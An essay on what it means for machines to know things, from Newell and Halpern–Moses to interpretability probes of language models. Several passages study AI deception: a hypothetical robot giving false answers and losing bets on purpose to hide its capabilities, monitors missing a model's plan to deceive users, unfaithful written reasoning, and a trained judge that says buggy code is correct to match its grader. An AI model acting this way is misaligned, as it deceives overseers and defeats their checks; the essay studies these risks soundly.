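Allen Newell's 1982 article "The Knowledge Level" treats knowledge as something an observer ascribes to a machine in order to predict what it will do. Suppose a robot has the goal of keeping a house cool. If we assume that it knows that the house is too warm, knows that opening a window will help, and chooses actions it knows will serve its goals, we can predict that it will open the window. We don't have to say how the robot stores this knowledge. Newell assigned symbols to a lower level of description, so two robots with quite different symbols could have the same knowledge. But behaviour seldom supports only one ascription. The same robot might have opened the window because it knew that the air was stale and had the goal of keeping it fresh.

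Rosenschein defined a machine's knowledge by the correlation between its state and its environment. In his theory of situated automata, a machine's state carries the information that the house is warm if the machine is in that state only when the house is warm. In *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) point out that knowledge defined this way can obey a standard logic of knowledge even if the machine stores no formulas.

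They also used the theory to build machines. According to the entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* in a survey of agent designs, the designer first specifies an agent in a logic of knowledge. A compiler then turns the specification into a digital machine that meets it, responds within a provable time limit and contains no symbolic expressions. The sentences about what the machine knows belong to its designer, just as Quine's sentence about the mouse belonged to the person who reported its fear.

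### The local-state definition

Engineers who design computer networks also talk about what machines know. They say, for example, that once a computer receives an acknowledgement, it knows that its message has arrived and can safely delete its copy. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, made this kind of talk precise. They describe a system by listing its possible runs, which are complete histories of everything in it. A point is a run together with a time. At each point, each machine has a local state, which is everything available inside it at that moment. The definition is then:

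A machine in local state *s* knows *p* if and only if *p* is true at every point of the system where the machine is in *s*.

In symbols, let R be the set of runs, and let s(*i*, *r*, *t*) be the local state of machine *i* at time *t* in run *r*:

K(*i*, *p*) is true at (*r*, *t*) if and only if *p* is true at every point (*r*′, *t*′) of R with s(*i*, *r*′, *t*′) = s(*i*, *r*, *t*)

This is Hintikka's definition with points in place of possible worlds, except that the right-hand side no longer contains "knows". It refers only to the machine's state and the points at which the machine is in that state.

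The definition gives the right result for the acknowledgement. A sender that has received one knows that the message has arrived, provided it is in that state only at points where the message has arrived. But after the receiver sends the acknowledgement, it is in the same state whether the network delivers the acknowledgement or loses it, so it doesn't know that the sender knows the message has arrived.

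Halpern and Moses also consider basing a machine's knowledge on its complete history instead of its local state, in which case it never forgets anything. With local states it can forget, because different histories may lead to the same state. They deny that there is a single correct account of what it is for a processor to know something. For some purposes, they say, we might count as knowledge only what appears explicitly in a part of its memory set aside as a database, which is close to the stored-sentence view.

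### One sensor in two houses

Suppose a factory makes sensors with a single bit of memory, which reads ON or OFF. It installs one in house A, in a shaded hall, where the sensor reads ON only when the house is warm. It installs an exact duplicate in house B, beside a window. Sunlight heats that sensor directly, so it reads ON when the house is warm or the day is sunny. If we ignore everything else, each house has four possible states:

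| Conditions | Reading in house A | Reading in house B |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and sunny | ON | ON |
| Warm and cloudy | ON | ON |
| Cold and sunny | OFF | ON |
| Cold and cloudy | OFF | OFF |

When the sensor in house A reads ON, the house is in one of the first two states. It is warm in both, so the sensor knows that it is warm. When the sensor in house B reads ON, the house may be in any of the first three states. It is cold in one of them, so the sensor doesn't know that it is warm, only that it is warm or sunny.

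If both sensors read OFF, the position is reversed. The one in house B then knows that its house is cold and that the day is cloudy, while the one in house A knows only that its house is cold. Each set of states is a proposition, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions about each house, and we can count how many the sensor knows:

| Reading | States left in A | Propositions known in A | States left in B | Propositions known in B |
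|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| OFF | 2 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

On a warm, cloudy day the two sensors are physically identical, both read ON, and both houses are warm. Only the sensor in house A knows that it is warm, because the one in house B would also have read ON if the day had been cold and sunny. The proposition is of the same kind and true in both houses, so the case is more like Henry looking at a real barn in each of his two districts than like Twin Earth, where Oscar's word "water" has a different subject matter. An engineer who took the sensor out of house B and studied its circuits could not discover what it knew there without also knowing about the window.

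The sensor contains no sentences, so the objects of its knowledge can't be sentences that it stores. The familiar inference still works. If Bob believes everything the sensor in house A knows, and the sensor reads ON, then Bob believes that house A is warm. The variable bound by "everything" ranges over sets of states.

What a machine knows also depends on where we draw its boundary. Suppose house B has a second sensor that detects only whether the day is sunny. On a warm, cloudy day, the first sensor rules out the cold, cloudy state and the second rules out both sunny states, leaving only the warm, cloudy one. Neither sensor knows that the house is warm, but a controller whose local state included both readings would. In such cases, Halpern and Moses say the group has distributed knowledge, which is what someone would know if they knew everything each member knows.

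### Who decides which states are possible

The verdict on house A depends on a list of possible states that doesn't come from the sensor. Halpern and Moses say that a system has a natural set of runs once we make suitable assumptions about its properties and its environment. In *What Can Machines Know?*, Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) found that the properties of this kind of knowledge depend on such assumptions in crucial and subtle ways.

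A small change to the list can remove the sensor's knowledge. Suppose the sensor in house A might break and stick at ON. It then reads ON in a state where the house is cold, so it never knows that the house is warm, even when it is working perfectly. Or suppose the factory keeps no record of where each sensor goes, so we treat both houses as possible locations. The system then has eight states. The sensor reads ON in five of them, and its house is cold in one of those five, so it doesn't know in either location that its house is warm.

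Engineers can often justify a list by the purpose of the analysis. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) treats a driver, a car and the outside world as three parts of one system, where the outside world includes whatever is relevant to the case, such as whether a policeman is watching. *Knowledge in multi-robot systems* (2025) represents the environment as a machine that changes state partly according to an adversary's choices, which suits a designer who wants her robots to succeed whatever happens. If she proves that a robot in a given state knows its path is clear, she has proved that the path is clear whenever the robot is in that state, provided her assumptions hold. If an assumption is false, something may block the path while the robot is in that state, in which case the robot doesn't know the path is clear.

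Choosing a list is like choosing the contextualist's set R of possibilities that a speaker may not ignore. Someone who calls the sensor reliable leaves out broken sensors, while a safety inspector includes them. As with Bob and the ambulance dispatcher, neither has to be wrong about the actual sensor.

The definition also differs from ordinary talk about people when the world changes and the knower does not. A machine knows exactly the same propositions at any two points of a system where it is in the same local state, because the same set of points determines what it knows at both. Two duplicate machines, however, can be in the same state and know different things. If we put both houses in one system, both sensors can read ON and still differ in what they know, because what each sensor knows depends on the points at which that sensor reads ON. In ordinary talk, the citizen knew that Lincoln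 was President until Lincoln died, though the citizen's own state was the same just before the death and just after it. If one system includes both moments, then by this definition he didn't know that Lincoln was President even while Lincoln was alive. He could count as knowing it if we left the assassination out of the system, but the assassination actually happened. The definition therefore seems too strict for people unless we ignore possibilities that we know to be real.

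### The price of the definition

In other ways the definition is too generous, because like Hintikka's it leads to logical omniscience. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of someone who multiplies two huge prime numbers and honestly tells an agent the result. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the primes are the same at every point where the agent has this information. By the definition, the agent therefore knows which primes they are, even though there may be no way to compute them in a reasonable time.

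In *The 'Logical Omniscience' of Reactive Systems*, Seel (1991) finds that omniscience is a problem even for fast-acting machines that manipulate no formulas. It arises in a new form once we give a formal account of what they know. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that, under their definition, a processor can know something without being aware of it or computing anything to get it. By that definition, even a machine that is always in the same state knows every proposition that is true throughout the system. They add that we often have to take a processor's computing power into account if we want knowledge to match what it can do.

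The definition also implies that a machine that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. When the sensor in house B reads ON, it doesn't know that the house is warm. This is true in all three states that remain possible, so the sensor knows that it doesn't know. The implication is harmless for a sensor but false of people. If Bob firmly believes that the bridge is closed when it is open, he doesn't know that it is closed, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.

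To allow for mistakes, we need a separate account of belief. Halpern and Moses provide one that can combine stored sentences with the local-state idea. We can assign a processor belief in any formulas we like, as long as its beliefs depend only on its history. The assignment counts as knowledge if no processor believes anything false at any point in any run. We could, for example, let a processor believe only the sentences in its database. It would then know only what it has stored, so it would not be omniscient, but whether the stored sentences were knowledge would depend on how the database was connected with the rest of the system. The ban on false beliefs is severe, since a single false entry in any possible run reduces the whole assignment to belief. The account also takes for granted what the stored sentences mean.

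Wolpert's other complaint is that definitions of this kind let in things that know nothing. A rock on the moon is warmer when the sun shines on it, so with a suitable choice of states we could say that the rock knows whether it is in sunlight. He replies that anything with knowledge can answer questions about what it knows, and he builds this requirement into his theory. Write *u* for a complete history of the universe and Γ(*u*) for the value of some quantity in that history. An inference device consists of a setup X(*u*), which includes the question it is considering, and an answer Y(*u*), which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The device infers Γ if and only if:

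for every possible value γ, there is a setup *x* such that, in every *u* with X(*u*) = *x*, Y(*u*) = 1 if and only if Γ(*u*) = γ

Neither the rock nor the sensor in house A has a setup that lets us ask it questions, but we could easily add a switch to the sensor, with positions marked "warm?" and "cold?", and a lamp that lights for "yes". The sensor would then satisfy the basic condition, which shows how little machinery it takes to answer questions about one subject. Wolpert sets further conditions for knowledge, and on his full theory an agent may know A and know that A implies B without knowing B.

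### Flint's physical definitions

We can't always rely on a machine's answers to find out what it knows. Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that has acquired sophisticated knowledge of human psychology. Its owner would want to know, but a deceptive machine might give false answers and even lose bets on purpose to seem less capable. Flint therefore looked for a definition of knowledge that would let us examine a region of space and tell from its physical state whether knowledge is accumulating there. In a series that begins with *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (Flint 2021), he tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

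The first definition is that a region accumulates knowledge if it comes to resemble the world more closely, as a map resembles a coastline. But a computer can store the same map as zeros and ones, which don't look like a coastline.

The second definition replaces resemblance with mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing we remove, on average, by learning the state of another. We can calculate it for the two houses if we assume that the four combinations of conditions are equally likely. Before we look at the sensor, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether the house is warm. In house A the reading removes all of it. In house B the sensor reads ON three-quarters of the time, and the chance that the house is warm is then two-thirds, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. When it reads OFF, no uncertainty remains. The mutual information is therefore:

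1 − ¾ × 0.918 ≈ 0.31 bits

This refinement is useful because the local-state definition implied only that the sensor in house B doesn't know that it is warm. But mutual information is far too common to be knowledge. Light that bounces off people and buildings and then strikes a rock makes tiny changes to the rock's electrons, so the rock gains a great deal of information about human affairs.

The third definition excludes the rock by counting only information in a digital layer. A computer has such a layer because we can group its physical configurations into patterns of zeros and ones, and predict how these patterns will change without knowing the physical details. But a video camera has a digital layer too. By this definition, a camera that records all day accumulates much more knowledge than a person who watches the same scene, although the person is far better at building models of what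 she sees and acting on them.

The camera's information doesn't affect any action, so the fourth definition identifies knowledge by its effect on action. Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, explains this with two self-driving go-karts. One uses a camera to estimate the shape of the next turn and plans its path. The other drives straight until it hits a wall, makes a small correction and carries on. If we froze the world just as each kart entered a right turn, and replaced the turn with a left one, the first kart would do worse than if it had approached a left turn from the beginning, because it would already have committed to turning right. The second kart would bump its way round as usual. Flint proposes measuring a machine's knowledge by how much such swaps harm its performance across many similar environments.

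This test gives the right result for a kart that bumps into walls while recording everything on a hard drive. That kart has more information about the track than the kart that plans, but the swap doesn't harm its performance, so by this measure it doesn't know about the turn. The test is less reliable at telling knowledge from false belief, since a kart with a mistaken model of the track might be just as committed to it.

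In Flint's own counterexample, a ship's crew draw an accurate map of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on it, so the fourth definition implies that no knowledge accumulated on board, yet any visitor to the ship would have seen the map being drawn. Counting what the crew could have done with the map had they survived doesn't save the definition, because Flint has the ship sail into a storm that is certain to destroy it. He also rejects the definition for a practical reason, which is that he would worry about a vacuum cleaner that was building a model of human psychology even if it hadn't yet acted on the model.

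One reader, Charlie Steiner, commented that we credit the ship with knowledge because we expect maps to have readers. If so, the map's physical state isn't enough to make it knowledge, and we would also have to check its surroundings for possible readers. Flint wanted to point to a region and test it for knowledge, but the example of the two houses had already shown that what a sensor knows depends on what lies outside it.

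### One state under many codings

Expected readers also bring in a convention for reading the machine's state, and a physical state can fit many conventions. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, starts with a device that has a knob, a switch and a pointer, each with two positions. The pointer moves to its second position only when the knob is in its second position and the switch is in its first. We can label the two positions of each part "true" and "false" in either order, which gives eight labellings. Under one of them, the pointer shows "true" exactly when the knob and the switch both do, so the device computes "and". If we reverse all three labels, the pointer shows "true" when at least one of them does, so it computes "or". Each labelling gives a different logical function, and Stoica holds that nothing in the device makes any one labelling correct.

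He extends this to whole programs. Suppose a computer keeps its input in memory and has a clock that counts its steps. The argument is:

1. Because of the clock, the computer is never in the same state at two different steps.
2. Because it keeps its input, it is never in the same state at the same step of two runs with different inputs.
3. So the runs for different inputs never meet.
4. We can therefore exchange the labels of any two runs, step by step, and every transition will still follow the rules of the program.

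We can thus read the same run equally well as a calculation about the number 7 or about the number 12. Stoica concludes that there is no objective fact about which number a computer is thinking of. If what a machine knows depends on what its states represent under some coding, then there is no objective fact about what it knows either.

Philosophers call arguments of this kind triviality arguments. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. David Chalmers replied that computations have structure, so the parts of the data must correspond to parts of the physical system that affect one another in the right way. Stoica answers that computer science doesn't require this, because a universal machine can simulate others with more symbols or more internal states than it has. He seems right about "computation"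 as he uses the word. But a theory of what machines know can require more than simulation does, so his answer doesn't show that Chalmers's requirement is wrong for knowledge.

The objection does not apply to the local-state definition, which depends on which points share a state, not on what the state is called. If we relabel the sensor's readings and call its ON state OFF, the sensor in house A will still be in that state only when the house is warm. The many codings are therefore a problem for the view that machines know what their stored sentences mean, but not for the view that a state carries information about whatever is true whenever the machine is in that state. The drawback of the second view is that it treats an encrypted file exactly like an unencrypted one. To say which part of all that information is knowledge in a more useful sense, we still need to choose among codings.

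Some commenters on Flint's first post suggested choosing the simplest. One proposed that a thing knows a fact if it contains a sufficiently simple representation of it. Researchers who study neural networks rely on a similar idea when they read information from a network with a probe, a deliberately simple classifier. Stoica's demonstration supports this reply. His program takes six coins, worth 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 25 cents, and checks whether two piles have equal value. It checks only the case with every coin in one pile, and gets a difference of 60 cents. Stoica can convert this result into the result for any other division. For the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin against the rest, the conversion subtracts twice the value of the coins moved, 60 − 2 × 30 = 0, so the division is fair. But the person who does the conversion has to add up the coins herself, so it is more natural to say that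 she worked out the answer than that the computer already had it. Stoica grants that the time needed to read off the results for every division doubles with each extra coin.

However, simplicity needs a measure. Chloe Thompson, another commenter, suggested measuring how much a physical object shortens the shortest program that produces the fact, but she then noticed that a short program may take an enormously long time to run. For example, a program that finds the prime factors of a number is short, so by this measure the product of two huge primes is a simple representation of them. A better measure would also have to count running time, and it would then depend on a limit that nobody has specified, as Soysal's account of mathematical knowledge does.

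The other reply is that how a machine uses its memory helps settle what the memory describes. The planning go-kart turns its wheels to the right, and we can't explain why if we read its memory as describing a left turn. Stoica grants that a user interface settles the interpretation for its user, but he imagines clients sending a server requests encrypted with different keys, so that one calculation answers different questions for different people. Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly argued that we could get different minds from a complex system by connecting it to the world through different interfaces. In these cases, what a machine knows depends on its connections, as it did for the sensor. The cases don't show that a go-kart with one set of wheels and one camera lacks definite information about the turn ahead.

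A definition based only on use leaves out the sunken map, and one based only on simplicity has no obvious limit, but the two criteria work better together. In reply to a comment about the rock, Flint said that he wanted to define what is both informative and ready for action. A sailor could have steered by the ship's map as soon as he unrolled it, but to steer by the rock he would first have had to reconstruct the coastline from the positions of the rock's electrons.

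## What research on language models shows about their knowledge of propositions

A large language model such as ChatGPT is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that the network turns each word of the text into a long list of numbers, then updates these lists in many successive layers. The numbers for "sat", for example, may come to reflect that "cat" came before it. These temporary numbers are the network's activations. Its weights are the lasting numbers that control the updates, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Researchers with a copy of a model can read and alter all these numbers, which nobody can do with a brain. They can therefore test whether a state inside the model depends on a sentence's wording or on the proposition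 it expresses.

### Why a list of concepts is not enough

Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the network could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Identifying the proposition would still leave open the network's attitude to it. If a network represents that a war has started, this might be a belief, a goal, or something it is supposing to work out what would follow. Chalmers therefore argues for propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its attitudes to propositions.

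Some of the best-known research has found representations of concepts rather than propositions. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used one with 34 million entries on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and only about 100 entries were active at a time. One entry responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model constantly brought up the bridge. But if the entries for the bridge and for largeness were both active, we could not tell from that alone whether the model represented the bridge as large.

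Chalmers proposes that researchers work towards a thought log, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. Part of a log for a chess program might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The program wins the game |
| Judgement, with probability 0.8 | If the queen moves to f8, the program wins |
| Goal | The queen moves to f8 |

Each row of the log pairs an attitude with a proposition, as the relational analysis does. No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only currently active attitudes, which would be in a network's activations. The log would then omit attitudes stored in the weights, which he compares to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Alternatively, one could query the log about particular propositions.

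In 1974, Lewis asked how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Nobody has all those facts about a person, but researchers nearly have them for a neural network. They still need a theory of which facts give a state its content. According to Chalmers, most such theories rely on information, on use, or on both. In a theory based on information, a state represents cats because it correlates with cats under the right conditions. In one based on use, it represents cats because it leads to processing and behaviour directed at cats. Stalnaker's account of belief also combined information and use.

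Chalmers does not require contents to be built like sentences. He counts a mouse's internal map of its surroundings as a generalized propositional attitude. The map can be right or wrong, and we can describe its content as a set of possible worlds or as a spatial layout. Language models seem to have states of this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 models and used them to estimate roughly where cities and landmarks are and when events happened, even when they varied the prompt. A log made only of sentences would describe such a map badly, since it would need 499,500 entries (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2) to record the distance between every pair of a thousand cities.

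The generalized notion is broad enough to include thermostats, which Chalmers says plausibly represent the temperature. Researchers can therefore keep logs without first deciding whether machines have minds, but a log entry would not show that the system believes or knows anything in the ordinary sense.

### Changing the words and keeping the proposition

If a state has a proposition as its content, it should survive a change of wording that leaves the proposition the same. Suppose a probe reads from a network's activations whether the doctor treated the nurse. Write r(*s*) for the probe's reading when the network processes the sentence *s*. The test then has two parts:

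r("The doctor treated the nurse") = r("The nurse was treated by the doctor")

r("The doctor treated the nurse") ≠ r("The nurse treated the doctor")

A probe that registers only which people and actions a sentence mentions passes the first part but fails the second, while a probe that registers only who comes first does the reverse. We can make the first part harder by replacing the passive sentence with a Spanish translation. The activations as a whole will always differ, because the network has to keep track of the wording to predict the next word, so we test only whether some part of them stays the same.

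Church also used translation, but to argue about the meaning of belief reports rather than the content of a machine's internal state. If a network passed this test, that would count against the view that the state's object is an English sentence. It would not refute Fodor, because a network that translated English and Spanish into one internal code would also pass. The test also depends on which sentences we take to express the same proposition. On Salmon's view, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same one, but a network that treated them alike would be bad at predicting how Superman stories continue.

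Early results suggested that models stored something closer to sentences. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer produced "Paris", and restored the original activations layer by layer to see which layers restored the answer. The last layer was important, as expected, but so was a middle layer. By changing that middle layer, they could make the model produce "Rome" instead, and even produce advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But Chalmers reports that other researchers soon found the edit fragile. The edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and such editing methods handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

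In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a similar failure called the reversal curse. Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not complete "B is A". GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. Models could work out the reverse when "A is B" was in the prompt, so the difficulty was with facts stored in the weights.

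This failure doesn't show that the models had stored only sentences. A model that can name the mother but not the son may have information that it can use for one task but not another, like Elga and Rayo's speller, who can't think of a word that ends in "mt".

Later work found more in common between different wordings. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced the intermediate steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model, turned particular inputs into outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features were active for the same concepts in English, French and Chinese, and that parts specific to each language handled only the final step of translation. The old objection about "cheese" and "fromage" is therefore much weaker for this model. But features for concepts bear mainly on the first part of the test, since we can't tell from a shared feature for "doctor" whether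 the doctor gave the treatment or received it.

Other researchers have looked for a representation of truth in models' activations. They use truth probes, which are classifiers trained on the activations that true and false statements produce, in the hope that they will also sort statements on new subjects. In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes often failed on sentences with "not" added. A probe that detected truth would have reversed its answer, since adding "not" to a true statement makes it false. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that probes carried over better when they were trained on statements together with their negations. Even so, a probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely repeated. Chalmers adds that training a probe requires knowing which statements are true, which is easy for a board game but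 much harder for most subjects we would like to ask about.

### How a model joins a name to a country

If a text says that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in France, a reader must keep track of who lives where. Psychologists and AI researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models sentences such as "Greg and Laura live in the capital cities of Italy and France respectively" and asked which city Greg lives in. To answer "Rome", the model must connect Greg with Italy and also recall Italy's capital. In an easier version, each name was in the same sentence as its own country. In the harder version, both names and both countries are in one sentence, so a correct answer suggests that the model does more than link words within a sentence.

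*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) located a small part of the activations that mainly encodes order and helps determine which things the model binds together. It works roughly as if the first person and the first attribute in a text shared one numbered tag, and the second person and attribute shared another. If the text is reordered to mention Laura before Greg, the tags may change, but each person is still paired with the same attribute. To test for a proposition, we should therefore compare the pairs, not the tags. The study analyzed only questions that go from a person to an attribute, so its results do not show whether the same mechanism works from an attribute to a person.

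Feng, Stuart Russell and Steinhardt used binding to build propositional probes in 2024. The method has four steps:

1. A name probe finds the names in the activations, such as Greg and Laura.
2. A country probe finds the countries, such as Italy and France.
3. A binding probe compares each name with each country in a special part of the activations, where things that the model has bound together have similar values.
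4. The matches give whole propositions, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

Ordinary probes must be trained separately for each proposition, so 50 names and 50 countries would require 2,500 probes. The propositional method needs only its three probes. It works because the propositions have recurring parts, as structured propositions do. The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and reported that they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations with the same content. These probes therefore go some way towards passing both parts of the test.

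The researchers ran the test in a small world they had set up in advance, and Chalmers calls the method highly regimented. The binding probe detects that Greg is paired with Italy, but the researchers supply the relation "lives in". If a text said that Greg hated Italy, the two might also be bound together, and something else would have to distinguish hating Italy from living there.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) shuffled the texts and found that the part of the activations it linked with binding kept its overall structure. The position of this part varied between contexts, but in a consistent way. The paper also considers a text implying that a chief executive is female, and reports that the internal state could capture this binding rather than the stereotype that chief executives are men. This is evidence that the state reflects the text's content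 and not just which words usually occur together.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of the second part, in which the people swap roles. It examines what Wes Gurnee and colleagues called a model's workspace. Each word in the model's vocabulary has a direction in the activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word. By measuring the activity along these directions, researchers can read the workspace as a list of words. A safety monitor might use the list to see what a model is about to do, but "The model plans to deceive the user" and "The user plans to deceive the model" could produce the same list.

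Dawlah and colleagues wrote sets of sentences in which a target person either performs or undergoes an action and is mentioned either first or second. They also varied the grammar, using active and passive sentences, relative clauses and other constructions. They tested whether probes could identify the roles of pairs of people who had not appeared in the probes' training. In all three models, probes given the full activations almost always succeeded. Probes given only the workspace had accuracy close to chance, and lower than that of probes given an equally large random part of the activations. The test used constructions that were also in the training, so this result doesn't show that the probes would work on new ones.

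The researchers also pushed the activations in a direction associated with performing the action. To see what counts as success, suppose we measure on a scale how strongly the model favours "the doctor" when asked who treated someone, with zero meaning no preference:

| Sentence | Before the push | After the push |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the nurse | +4 | +6 |
| The nurse treated the doctor | −4 | −2 |
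| Difference | 8 | 8 |

In this invented case, the push makes the model more likely to say "the doctor" whichever sentence it has read, but the model distinguishes the sentences as well as before. A push that altered the binding itself would change the difference between the model's answers to the sentences. The real pushes moved the answers in two of the three models, but they changed this difference no more than control pushes of the same strength did. Removing the ten most active workspace directions specifically damaged binding in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT.

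The full activations therefore contained information about who did what to whom that the list of words left out. This supports Chalmers's claim that we need propositions as well as concepts. It also explains why a monitor could miss a plan to deceive the user even if the model's internal state distinguished that plan from its opposite.

### What knowing adds to information

A probe can succeed without showing what information a model uses. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. From the network's activations, their probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But as Goldstein and Levinstein point out, a powerful enough probe could read the list of moves from the activations and apply the rules to work out the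 board, even if the network didn't represent it.

The researchers therefore changed the activations to correspond to a white disc instead of a black one on a square. The network then chose moves that suited the altered board. This shows that it was using the information, although later work found that some of its success came from a collection of simpler rules. The board state is therefore better evidence of an attitude than the rock's traces of human affairs, which don't affect what the rock does.

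A system can use information without having knowledge. Suppose a propositional probe reads LivesIn(Greg, Italy) from a model that has just processed a false news report. If Greg lives in Peru, the model doesn't know that he lives in Italy, though it may know that the report says he does. The local-state definition also implies that the model lacks this knowledge if it could be in the same state while Greg lives elsewhere. A probe trained on small worlds like this one can show which proposition the model has taken from a text, but to find out whether the model knows that proposition, we also have to check whether it is true.

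Truth is not enough for knowledge either. Suppose an engineer edits a model to say that a bridge is closed, having picked the claim at random, and the bridge happens to be closed. Even if the edit were so thorough that the model gave the same answer in every language and planned routes around the bridge, we would hesitate to say that it knows the bridge is closed, because, like Gettier's Smith, it is right by luck. Another model might have the same weights because it learned of the closure from the council's announcements, and no probe could distinguish the two.

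AI researchers often use "knowledge" without the conditions that philosophers attach to it. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compared standard definitions from philosophy with research on language models, and found inconsistencies and gaps in how researchers conceive of knowledge. When researchers report that a model knows a fact, they may mean only that the model usually gives the right answer.

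### Chalmers's answers to externalism

Physical duplicates with different beliefs are rare among people, but engineers copy language models every day. Suppose one copy handles traffic reports for Ann's town and another handles them for a different town with its own bridge. Both receive the message "The bridge is closed" and have identical activations. The reports are about different bridges, so a log based only on the activations could not identify which proposition either copy had accepted.

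Chalmers offers three ways of dealing with this. Interpreters can include facts about the environment along with facts about the network, which gives the most complete answer, but they may not know in advance which facts matter, and some of the relevant facts may be unknown. They can log only narrow content, which the two copies share. Or they can combine the two approaches, using facts about the environment where they have them and descriptions elsewhere. If nobody knows whether a model is on Earth or Twin Earth, they might log "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

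Narrow content may be enough to predict what a system will do next, since both copies will advise drivers to take another road. It can't be enough for a log of what each copy knows, because one bridge may be closed and the other open, and only a true report can give a copy knowledge. The mixed approach avoids this problem when we know which bridge the report is about.

Descriptions such as "around here" also suit people better than language models. A model may run on computers in several countries and answer questions about places it has no other connection with. Chalmers mentions the possibility that models instead inherit meanings from the natural language they use. If a model's word "water" gets its meaning from other speakers, as Putnam's word "elm" did, the most important environment is that of the people who wrote its training text, not the computer's.

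### What a log might leave undecided or hide

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises an older problem about interpretation. Davidson held that a person has whatever attitudes make the best rational sense of her. But incompatible sets of attitudes might make equally good sense of the same system. If a robot opens a window, we could say that it wants the house cool or that it wants the air fresh. If nothing favors one description over the other, a thought log records the interpreter's choice rather than a fact about the robot. The paper concludes that we must either give up this way of assigning attitudes or find stricter constraints.

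Chalmers can answer part of this by looking inside the robot. If it opens the window because of a signal from its thermometer, and has no sensor for stale air, then the first description is much better. Evidence about a state's causes and effects rules out many interpretations that would fit the behaviour alone, but it may not rule out all of them. A network that had only encountered warm, stale rooms might have a single state that responded to both warmth and staleness, and we could describe that state either way. Then it seems better to record in the log that the content is indefinite than to pick one proposition.

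A log can also hide differences in how systems store what they believe. One network might store an answer to the question whether *p* or *q*, while another stores only *p* and works out the answer when asked. A log that lists "*p* or *q*" for both omits this difference, which may affect how they behave. If someone edits the second network so that it no longer accepts *p*, its answer to the other question may change as well, while the first network could go on giving the old one. Chalmers's plan to log only active attitudes avoids listing "*p* or *q*" before anyone asks, and he also suggests recording the mechanism behind each attitude. Researchers could use that record to predict the effects of the edit, but the mechanism would then explain much of the behavior, and the proposition would mainly identify what the mechanism had produced.

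### Whether training can make a model report what it believes

It would be simpler to ask a model what it believes, and some models write out their reasoning before they answer, in sentences that express propositions. Chalmers warns that this text is often an inaccurate log of the model's attitudes. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often gave false explanations of why they had said something. Written reasoning may also omit important attitudes.

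In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a capable AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about matters its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. An answer is honest, on their definition, if it gives the value that the system itself considers most probable. If P is the system's own probability, *o* is what it observes, and the question is about a variable *Y*, then:

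the answer *y* is honest if and only if P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible value *y*′

An honest answer can be false. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman may honestly make the wrong call.

To show how training for honesty can go wrong, they describe a system that judges whether computer code is correct, while a human engineer grades its answers. The argument is:

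1. During training, the engineer's judgement of the code is always right.
2. So a system that predicts what the engineer would say earns as much reward as a system that gives its own honest judgement.
3. The training procedure is indifferent between systems that perform equally well in training.
4. So it may produce the system that predicts the engineer.
5. Some code outside the training set contains a bug that the engineer would miss. There, the system may know about the bug and still say that the code is correct.

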